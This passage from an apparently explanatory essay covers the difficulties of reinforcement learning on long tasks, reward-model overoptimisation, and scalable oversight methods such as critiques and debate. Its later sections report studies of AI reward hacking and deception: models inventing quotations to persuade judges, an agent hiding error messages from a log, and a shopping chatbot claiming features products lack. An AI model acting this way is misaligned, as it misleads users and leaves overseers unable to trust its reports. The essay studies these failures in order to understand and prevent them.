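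The table is pessimistic in counting every error as fatal. A programmer who makes a mistake at step 10 can find it at step 30 and fix it. An agent that can correct its own mistakes in this way can succeed at much longer tasks than its reliability per step suggests.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on training language models, describes a run in which successes were too rare. A model with 14 billion parameters had to fix real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from public software projects. The developers had stabilized the training after earlier failures, and it was still stable at step 146, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Most groups of attempts consisted entirely of failures and so produced no gradient. Having only about 280 training problems also hindered learning, as did the difficulty of telling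 which of about ten commands in an attempt had mattered.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested how the starting model affects learning. The researchers used supervised training to make one version of a model more likely to produce a desired output and another less likely, then applied the same algorithm and sparse reward to both versions and to the unmodified model. On a task that required a complete chain of reasoning, the version trained towards the output scored 85.9% with the reward and 26.6% without it. The unmodified model scored 10.2% with the reward and 3.92% without it, and the version trained away from the output stayed at zero. A model's failure to learn a task from a sparse reward is therefore only weak evidence that reinforcement learning could never teach the task to a better model.

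*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also found a weaker training signal on longer tasks. It used Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 actions, and measured how the average reward changed when the researchers slightly altered a model's parameters. On longer puzzles, the average reward was lower at every parameter setting. It also differed less between better and worse settings, and training has to follow these differences to improve the model.

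### Information, computation and waiting

Even when successes are common, a pass-or-fail result carries little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. The 100-step agent gives 0.95 bits per attempt at 99% reliability per step but only 0.05 bits at 95%, because its failure is then almost a foregone conclusion. A reward for an easy task is uninformative too, since success is the foregone conclusion.

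The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Simple arithmetic gives the same range. In pretraining, every token is a correct answer, which we can assume supplies about one bit. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for the whole attempt, so a 1,000-token attempt yields at most a thousandth of a bit per token, and a million-token attempt at most a millionth.

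Ord's estimate counts bits but ignores what they are about. Much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns choices that hardly matter, such as which of two synonyms an author used, while a reward concerns exactly what the developer wants. Pretraining also gives the model most of the knowledge it needs, and a few thousand well-chosen bits may be enough to change how it uses that knowledge. The estimate is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to take a lot of compute, especially for teaching something new, but it does not establish a limit on what the method can teach.

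In a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models and found that reinforcement learning typically took 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation when answering questions. Much of the improvement from training also came from the models learning to use longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. If that continues, further reinforcement learning will make its own episodes longer. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on scaling reinforcement learning were thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability was falling fast. The ratio of 10,000 to 100 is best treated as describing a few early models.

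Long attempts also waste computation when they go wrong early. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to research questions using text and images, reported that untrained agents would lose the right line of inquiry and then carry on for dozens of useless turns. It began training with a small limit on tool calls and raised it to 75 turns as the agent improved. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that the best limit depends on the task. A fixed limit of 50 steps helped on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands that involve several apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software functions. A method that adjusted the limit during training used 25% fewer tokens per step than GRPO halfway through training, and 11% fewer at the end than the alternative that used the most.

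Waiting for attempts to finish is harder to avoid than computation. A company can run thousands of attempts at once, but each round of training needs attempts by the updated policy, so the rounds have to follow one another. InstructGPT's training took 500 rounds. Those would take about three weeks if each attempt lasted an hour and nearly 42 years if each lasted a month, however many attempts ran at once. Training on stored attempts reduces the number of rounds, but the model then learns from the behaviour of an out-of-date policy.

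### When is a final reward enough?

The data needed to learn a task can grow polynomially or exponentially with the length of an episode. If it grows with the cube of the length, which is polynomial growth, doubling the length multiplies the data needed by eight. With exponential growth, each additional step multiplies the data needed by the same factor, so long tasks soon become infeasible.

Guessing a password of 20 binary digits shows how much frequent feedback can help. If a guesser learns only whether the whole password is correct, finding it takes about half a million attempts on average, because there are 1,048,576 possibilities. If someone confirms or rejects each digit, 20 checks are enough. But a guesser who already gets each digit right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of guessing the whole password, and so needs only about eight attempts on average, even without feedback on each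 digit.

Two theoretical papers extend this reasoning to language models. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, any method that uses only final rewards needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to how much more likely it must make good answers. If the starting model produces a good answer once in a million attempts, the method needs roughly a million evaluations. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a related "base model barrier". For answers that the starting model is hardly more likely to produce than random text, improvement may take a number of final-reward evaluations that grows exponentially with the answer's length. A reward that checks the answer after each token removes this exponential dependence.

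Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about learning from recorded episodes. They assumed that the total reward is the sum of rewards for the individual steps, and that the learner sees only the total. The learner fits a model that gives each step a score, choosing the scores so that their sums match the recorded totals. Christiano and colleagues had done much the same with their clips in 2017. If the learner then uses these scores to estimate how good a new policy is, the error is at most roughly

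H^(3/2) × √( C × ln(number of candidate reward models) / number of episodes )

where C measures how well the recordings cover the new policy's behaviour. For every situation and action, compare how often the new policy reaches it with how often it occurs in the recordings. C is the largest of these ratios.

Surprisingly, totals alone are enough to recover the scores for steps. An error of +5 early in an episode could cancel an error of −5 later, leaving the total correct but the steps wrong. But many episodes may pass through the same situation and then continue in different ways. If the errors before that situation varied between episodes, they could not cancel the errors in every continuation, and some totals would be wrong. Fitting the totals therefore forces the scores to be nearly right both before and after any situation that appears often in the recordings.

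The formula implies that ten times as many steps need at most 1,000 times as many episodes for the same accuracy, if C stays the same. This is a large increase, but not an exponential one. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later found that seeing only total rewards multiplies the data needed by H. The same paper proves that the data needed grows exponentially, at least in proportion to 2^H, if the final result is a success only when every step is correct. Rewards with partial credit can therefore be far easier to learn from than all-or-nothing rewards, even if both arrive at the end.

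The assumption about coverage is also harder to meet with language models. Different chess games can reach the same position, but a text can be reached only by writing its tokens in order, so the argument about many episodes passing through one situation doesn't help. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models that choose one token at a time, C essentially becomes a ratio of probabilities for whole texts. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% likelier, the whole text becomes about 13,800 times likelier. The theorem still holds when C is this large, but its guarantee can be too weak to be useful.

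*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for agents that collect new episodes as they learn. The amount of data the algorithm needs grows with H³/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best possible average reward, and with a measure of how varied the task's situations are. This is about H times as much data as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. A version that learns from comparisons between episodes is about as efficient as the original outcome-based algorithm.

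They also found tasks in which giving only the total reward at the end makes learning exponentially harder, even though an episode has only two steps. The rewards in these tasks depend on d features of the agent's actions and situation. With a reward after each step, known algorithms need a number of episodes that grows with d², but with only the total, every algorithm needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Two steps is the shortest episode in which the two kinds of reward differ, so the difficulty comes entirely from the missing step rewards. Rarer rewards can therefore make learning harder even when episodes are short.

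Chen and colleagues use an algorithm that estimates the reward and the value of future steps together. They prove that if it instead fits a reward model first and then plans with it, it can get stuck in behaviour that yields no informative new data, and in the worst case it never finds a good policy. Standard RLHF also fits a reward model first. It has worked on language tasks, where the starting model already produces informative attempts, but this proof is a reason not to assume it will also work on tasks that require more exploration.

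### The effective horizon

Worst-case theory poorly predicts which tasks are hard in practice. With A possible actions at each of T steps, there are A^T possible sequences, and if only one earns a reward, an algorithm may have to try nearly all of them. With four actions and 100 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences. Yet ordinary algorithms that explore at random learn many tasks of this length.

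Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for the reason in 155 game environments (67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 small grid worlds). In each, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and episodes last 10 to 200 steps. The researchers enumerated every reachable situation, more than 100 million in some environments, to calculate the best policy exactly.

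They then considered an agent that chooses each action as if all its later actions will be random. This gave an optimal policy in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, solved 80 of those 104 within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51. In a typical solvable game, a good first move improves the average result even if the player acts at random afterwards, so an algorithm can find that move without first learning everything that should follow it.

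The effective horizon generalises this observation. Its definition uses an agent that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random playouts to the end of the episode, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average total reward. If A is the number of available actions, choosing one action this way takes A^k × m attempts. The effective horizon is the exponent H for which A^H equals the fewest attempts per choice that still lead to an optimal policy. For example, if there are four actions, and one step of planning with 16 playouts is enough, each choice takes 64 attempts, which is 4³, so the effective horizon is 3. The agent can then solve a 100-step task with 6,400 attempts.

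Laidlaw and colleagues found that this measure was better than earlier theoretical bounds at predicting how much experience PPO and another standard algorithm needed. It also predicted when extra intermediate rewards or a pretrained policy would help. Both can reduce the number of playouts needed. For example, a playout by a competent policy is much more likely to show whether the last move was good.

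A natural extension would be to play out a language model's half-finished work to see how it ends, but the study did not include language models, and its games offered at most 18 actions at each step, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. More generally, a long task can be much easier to learn than its number of steps suggests if early progress improves the results of imperfect attempts, while a short task is hard if only a perfect attempt earns a reward. Scientific work includes both kinds of task. A cleaner measurement usually helps whatever the scientist does next, but an unusual hypothesis may look worthless until several difficult experiments have all succeeded.

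### Making the task longer and changing nothing else

Longer tasks are often harder in other ways too, so comparing a short task with a long one rarely isolates the effect of length. For *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that differed only in the number of actions they required. In Sudoku, for example, an agent filled in one cell at a time, so leaving more cells empty made the task longer without changing the rules or the kind of reasoning. They also used Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way, and a simulated online shop. Their main model was small, with 1.7 billion parameters.

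Making the puzzles longer was enough by itself to destabilise training. The agent improved on shorter puzzles, but on longer ones its performance rose and then collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the two difficulties described above, rare successes and a single reward shared among many steps.

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. The first lets the agent combine actions to fill several cells in one turn. This worked better when the agent chose how many to combine than when the number was fixed. The second divides the task into subgoals, such as completing one 3 × 3 block, and rewards the agent for each one. Both remedies made training more stable and improved the results on long tasks.

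Subgoals shorten the task and also make rewards more frequent, so we can't tell which change helped. They also require someone to know what a correct intermediate result looks like, which is easy in Sudoku but hard in research. Combining actions requires no additional judgements. The agent still has to fill every cell but makes fewer separate decisions, so the improvement suggests that the number of times an agent acts and observes the result matters more than the amount of work it does.

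Agents trained on shorter tasks could also solve longer ones. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells solved some with 45. Higher reliability per step can explain this. A model that is 95% reliable per cell completes 28% of 25-cell puzzles and 10% of 45-cell puzzles. If training on the short puzzles raises its reliability to 99%, those figures rise to 78% and 64%. In the study, the improvement did not extend to puzzles that required an unfamiliar solving technique. So short episodes can teach a model to keep doing something correctly for longer, but they do not teach skills that only long tasks require.

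This study supports the student's view that length itself is an obstacle. But two ordinary engineering techniques, combining actions and setting subgoals, were enough to overcome it on these tasks. The puzzles had known rules and exact checks, and we can't infer from a small model's Sudoku results how a much larger model would perform on months of laboratory work.

### A billion steps of robot data

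The student's case would have been stronger with evidence that more data and larger models fail to solve long tasks. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, found something like this in offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded behaviour and cannot make attempts of its own. They used four difficult simulated robot tasks: rearranging cubes, solving two different button puzzles and walking through a giant maze. The robot was rewarded only for reaching the goal. They trained four standard methods on datasets of one million to one billion recorded steps, up to 1,000 times the usual size.

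None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at the hardest one, which involved the cubes. As the data grew, performance often stopped improving well short of 100%. On the full dataset, the researchers also tried networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. These helped on some tasks, but neither they nor changes to learning rates, network designs and other settings solved the problem. Poor data is an unlikely explanation, because the same methods could do versions of the tasks with fewer objects, using data collected in the same way.

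The main suspected cause was temporal-difference learning, a common way of training a value function. The network learns to make its prediction at each step match the reward for that step plus its own prediction at the next, without waiting for the episode to end. If the prediction at step 100 is too high, the target for step 99 is too high, then the target for step 98, and so on back to the start. Small errors can accumulate this way over a long episode.

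To study this in isolation, Park and colleagues used a task like a combination lock with 512 positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary temporal-difference learning with a version that looks n steps ahead before relying on its own prediction. When n is 8, information passes from the goal to the start in 64 stages instead of 512. The accumulation of errors was strongly correlated with poor performance. Methods that shortened the horizon also scaled much better on the robot tasks, even with the original networks of 17 million parameters. The best overall was SHARSA, which the researchers designed to shorten both the chain of predictions and the sequence of decisions that the policy has to learn.

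This is good evidence that scale alone can fail on long tasks, but it concerns a particular family of algorithms. GRPO and similar methods for language models learn from the actual result of each attempt, which is unbiased but noisy, so they do not pass errors from one prediction to the next. Learning from an algorithm's own predictions reduces the noise but adds bias when those predictions are wrong. Many algorithms mix the two approaches, and longer episodes make both the noise and the bias worse.

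Shortening the horizon has its own limits. A simple method is to discount later rewards heavily, as Christiano and colleagues did in Atari, but then a reward that comes only at the end of a long task barely affects the agent's early choices. Cutting recordings into short segments can be worse. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this can make the best policy indistinguishable from an inferior one, even with unlimited data. Suppose one scientist labels every sample and another doesn't, and the labels matter only six months later. No recording of a single week would show who was working better. Combined actions and subgoals avoid this problem only if their designer knows which early steps will matter.

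### What human feedback changes

All these difficulties also arise when a computer program supplies a perfectly accurate reward, so replacing the human judges would not remove them. Human judges can also rank failures, which a pass-or-fail test cannot do. Suppose the agent that is 95% reliable per step fails all 64 attempts at its 100-step task. Some attempts will go wrong at once, while about three will get through the first 60 steps without an error. A pass-or-fail test gives all of them zero. A judge who can see how far each attempt got can prefer the better failures, which gives the agent something to learn from. The contractors who rewarded any progress towards overtaking in Enduro helped in this way. A program can also give partial credit, but somebody has to specify in advance what counts as progress.

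Human comparisons also carry little information, at most one bit for each choice between two attempts. Rankings can carry more. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine has 362,880 possible orders, so it can carry up to 18 bits. A comparison also doesn't show how much better the preferred attempt is, which is a further weakness for long work. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, judges prefer an attempt that is 5 points better 99.3% of the time, and one that is 10 points better 99.995% of the time. Telling these cases apart takes hundreds of comparisons. In the version of their theorem for human preferences, Jia and colleagues found that the possible error grows exponentially with the range of total rewards, which they trace to the Bradley–Terry formula. If quality varies more widely in long work than in short work, as seems likely when there are more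 steps to get right, this problem will get worse with length.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model also makes learning harder on long answers, because it adds up over the tokens while the reward model still gives only one score at the end. With the same β and the same range of scores, a policy that writes 10,000 tokens can drift only a hundredth as much per token as one that writes 100. Engineers can lower β to let the policy learn more, but this also gives it more freedom to exploit the reward model's mistakes. How much this matters depends on how many mistakes there are, and therefore on how well people can judge long work.

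## How accurate is human feedback on long work, and what does it cost?

Stiennon and colleagues collected more than 50,000 comparisons for two-sentence summaries, so 50,000 is a realistic number to plan for. At two minutes each, that many comparisons take about 1,700 hours, which ten people could finish in about a month. At four hours each, they take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. Video games took far less time to judge, with less than eight hours of human feedback for each Atari game.

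Expert time may be a bigger constraint than money. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid students between $1 and $9 to judge a program in ten minutes, paying the most for confident, correct verdicts. At the top rate, 200,000 hours of judging would cost $10.8 million, which a large AI company could afford. But only a protein chemist can compare two projects in protein chemistry, and few fields have 100 working years of expert time to spare. Longer comparisons also yield much less information per hour. At one bit per comparison, an hour of judging yields up to 30 bits when each comparison takes two minutes, but only a quarter of a bit when each takes four hours.

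### Overoptimisation

A company could save time by collecting fewer comparisons, but the reward model would then predict the judge's preferences less accurately. Training against it leads to what researchers call overoptimisation, in which the true quality of the policy's answers rises at first and later falls as the policy finds more answers that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for the human judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and used the large one to check whether its answers were really improving. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted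 the formula

R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here R is the gain in true quality over the starting model, as the large reward model scored it. The distance d is the square root of the average of ln( p(answer) / p₀(answer) ), the quantity that the RLHF penalty limits. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the smaller reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the formula was R = d × (α − β × d), with different values of α and β.

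If α is 1 and β is 0.5 in the formula for reinforcement learning, quality rises until the distance d reaches 2.7, where the gain is 1.36. Quality then falls, and at a distance of 7.4 the policy is no better than the starting model. The score that training maximises can keep rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice the decline.

Larger reward models had a lower β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models barely beat chance. Larger policies did not overoptimise more than smaller ones. Penalising the policy for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance from that model.

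Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying out different curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later showed that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule from theory that includes the amount of data. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

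√( the smaller of ln M and K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is d². A policy can therefore make use of more drift only if the number of comparisons grows exponentially. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model as the judge, the best gain followed this curve closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

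Such slow growth seems to favour long work, because a company loses little by collecting fewer comparisons. The 1,700 hours needed for 50,000 two-minute comparisons would be enough for about 420 four-hour ones. By the same rule, the smaller set would still give about three quarters of the gain, but 420 is well below the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn much. Neither study used human judges or long work, and long attempts can differ in more ways, so a reward model may need more examples.

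In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to the kinds of answers raters tend to like (quoted in Willison, 2024). He wrote that in practice developers couldn't run RLHF for long, because the language model soon learned to game the reward model. His examples of tasks with no clear measure of success were all short, such as summarising an article, telling a joke or answering a vague question about installing software.

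### Answers that look right

More comparisons help the reward model predict human raters' judgments more accurately, but they don't correct the raters' mistakes. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will score the wrong answer higher.

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common. In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students, who could write tests and run the program, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The judges assessed the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from both before and after reinforcement learning.

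| Task | Source of the reward in training | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests for each problem | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

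Training raised the judges' approval of the answers by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. In the worst case, the judges did worse than chance. The trained model invented quotations and statistics to support its wrong answers. Compared with before training, its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote while failing more of the full set.

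These results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The language model therefore had little chance of answering correctly, and the reward models were never given the passages, so they could not check its answers against them.

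The critics repeated the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and there was still no reward hacking. The cuts therefore explain the lack of learning better than they explain the hacking. The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems.

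In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers said that many developers' software cuts long inputs short. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real judges have no time to check a long article. That argument has some merit, since reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, five times as long as the human judges had. The experiment is good evidence that training teaches persuasion when nobody giving the reward can check the facts, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

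### Judging before the consequences

A judge may also read everything and still be wrong, because the value of the work depends on what happens afterwards. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised shoppers who could not see the products' features. A shopper might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on sale had it. A chatbot that claimed one did got a good rating at the end of the conversation, before the shopper discovered the problem.

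Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given right after its conversation with a shopper. They trained another using what they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rating is given only after a language model has simulated what happens following the purchase. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so raising false hopes does not improve the chatbot's rating. A language model also simulated the shoppers during training, but 200 people took part in the final test.

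People initially rated a chatbot that misled them about as highly as one that helped them. Users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings gave it 3.74 out of 5 at first, and 2.65 once they knew whether their purchase met their needs. They regretted 64% of their decisions. Users of the chatbot trained with hindsight gave it 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards, and regretted 23% of their decisions.

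These conversations lasted only a few turns, and the reward was inaccurate because the episode was so short, even though the student's phrase "short episodes and accurate, frequent rewards" pairs shortness with accuracy. The remedy was to extend the episode until its consequences were visible. Simulation avoids the wait only when the simulator can predict the outcome. It can easily predict whether a television will turn out to have a listed feature, but if it could predict the result of a new experiment, there would be no need to run the experiment.

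### When the judge sees only part of the work

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show its user a short report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF teaches when the judge sees less than the system does. In its main example, an agent has to install software and the judge sees only a log. The agent can install the software normally, skip the installation, or install it with a command that hides error messages.

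Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, and skipping the installation 0. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The log is empty both when the agent skips the installation and when it hides a failure. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, the judge values that log at 0.1 × −6, or −0.6.

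| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF would teach this agent to hide errors. Honest installation would look better only if the judge thought that an empty log meant a hidden failure at least two thirds of the time. A million more comparisons would not help, because they would only estimate the figures in the right-hand column more precisely.

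Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe an opposite failure, overjustification, in which a system wastes effort on showing that it has done well. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through the past week's work, leaving no time to plan the next. They prove that if what happened determines what the judge observes, any policy RLHF settles on that looks best to the judge but isn't must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a judge who weighs the visible evidence consistently, so real judges will probably do no better.

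A developer who knows what the judge would infer from each possible log can correct for those inferences. In small tests, this correction led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, different goals would have produced the same feedback, so no algorithm could have identified the judge's goal from the comparisons. Developers also rarely know their judges' beliefs this precisely.

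The example involves two pieces of software and a few commands. Lang and colleagues expect the same effect in much larger systems, with logs of thousands of lines. A judge who has no time to read such a log is in much the same position as one who cannot see it.

### Helping people to judge

The main response to these difficulties is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise work they could not judge well alone. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2024) argued that if evaluating work is easier than producing it, helping someone evaluate it should be easier still, so people should be able to train the AI that helps.

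The simplest kind of help is a critique. One model writes a program, another points out possible bugs, and the person only has to check whether each bug is real. To train critics, OpenAI had people insert bugs into programs and record each one. The trained critics missed fewer of these bugs than ordinary ChatGPT. People with a critic's help were also somewhat better at telling working programs from faulty ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Leike's verdict was "a resounding 'maybe'". Critics can also invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, and a judge then has to spend time dismissing them.

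In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks a winner. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors, so that the judge has to settle only the points in dispute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 507 people. The questions were about obscure scientific and technical subjects, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

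Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who heard from one AI adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, were right about 50% of the time. The accuracy of groups that decided by weighted vote rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would score 50%, and even after the judges read a debate, a reward from a single judge would still have been wrong about two times in five. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance.

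Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments is more encouraging about long documents. Debate has worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A person with three minutes to judge a long report is close to the first case, because they can't read it all but the debaters can point out the passages that matter.

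Testing whether a method helps a judge answer questions is weaker than testing whether it produces a reward that stays reliable when a model is trained on it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the stronger test, but using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human one. A Gemini model learned to solve competition-style maths problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged its solutions. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which earned reward by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

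With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, the pattern Gao and colleagues had described. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The lasting plateau matters more than the extra two points, because without the correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

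In early runs, though, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. That may be enough to point out an algebra mistake, but it is very little for explaining what went wrong in a month of research. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit rules out some useful arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AI systems cooperate instead, reducing their disagreement to a simple point that a weak judge can check.

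In recursive reward modelling, people judge work with the help of AI assistants that have themselves been trained with RLHF, each on a narrower task. To judge a research paper, for example, a scientist might use one assistant to check the statistics and another to compare the paper with earlier work. People can judge these narrower tasks more easily, perhaps with the help of still simpler assistants. All of the training depends on human judgement, but errors in a simpler assistant can carry over to the assistants trained with its help. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, considers it too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step reward models, particularly because open-ended work often has no correct answers against which to test them.

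Help can also make people's judgements less useful as a check on AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The judgements covered 3,957 items, including factual claims, conversations and records of AI agents at work. A vote among three people without help was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

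Shi and colleagues then gave people three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another version, Gemini divided each question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. The pattern is still worrying for training, because a human judge adds most to an AI judge when the AI is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an earlier study of fact-checking, had raised the possibility that an assistant would hurt people's accuracy on the items where it was least confident.

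How well oversight works also depends on how much more capable the system is than its judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the gap grew. Scalable oversight has improved some judgements and made one kind of training more stable, but it has not yet made people reliable judges of work far beyond their own ability.

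### Is length to blame?

None of these experiments made a task longer while keeping its difficulty and the judge's information the same, so they do not measure the effect of length alone. They do show that people misjudge short work, since the shopping conversations took a few turns and the software example needs only a few commands. Leike described another case, in which a small model learned to solve school arithmetic problems and people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When researchers trained the model only to be correct, people became worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. When researchers also trained it to write solutions that a small checking model would accept, against a rival that tried to get wrong solutions accepted, people became faster and more accurate. The problems were the same length in both cases, so the difference came from how clearly the model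 explained its work.

People can also judge long work accurately. People with no time limit provided the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions. The judges in that study had the same passages but only a fifth of the time it takes to read them.

Length matters mainly because reading takes time. Suppose a 100-page report contains one fatal error that any careful reader would spot. A judge who reads ten pages at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and one who reads all 100 will find it at ten times the cost. If the company pays for only ten pages of reading, the other 90 are as hidden from the judge as the missing error message. Longer work therefore costs more to judge accurately, but difficulty and missing information can make accurate judgement impossible however much the company pays. More hours will not help a judge who doesn't understand the proof or whose log omits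 the failure.

The student was right that people give poor feedback on much of scientific research, but mostly because the work is hard to evaluate and its value becomes clear late. For some tasks, waiting makes the judgement easier and more accurate. A user can tell that a program crashes without reading its code, and a buyer can see the television's picture once the set arrives. But waiting also makes the episode longer, often with a single reward at the end.

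## Can training succeed when one reward comes at the end of a long task?

By 2026, developers routinely trained language models in mathematics, programming and tool use by giving one reward at the end of each attempt. The reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches the known correct answer or a program passes its tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

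### One round of RLVR

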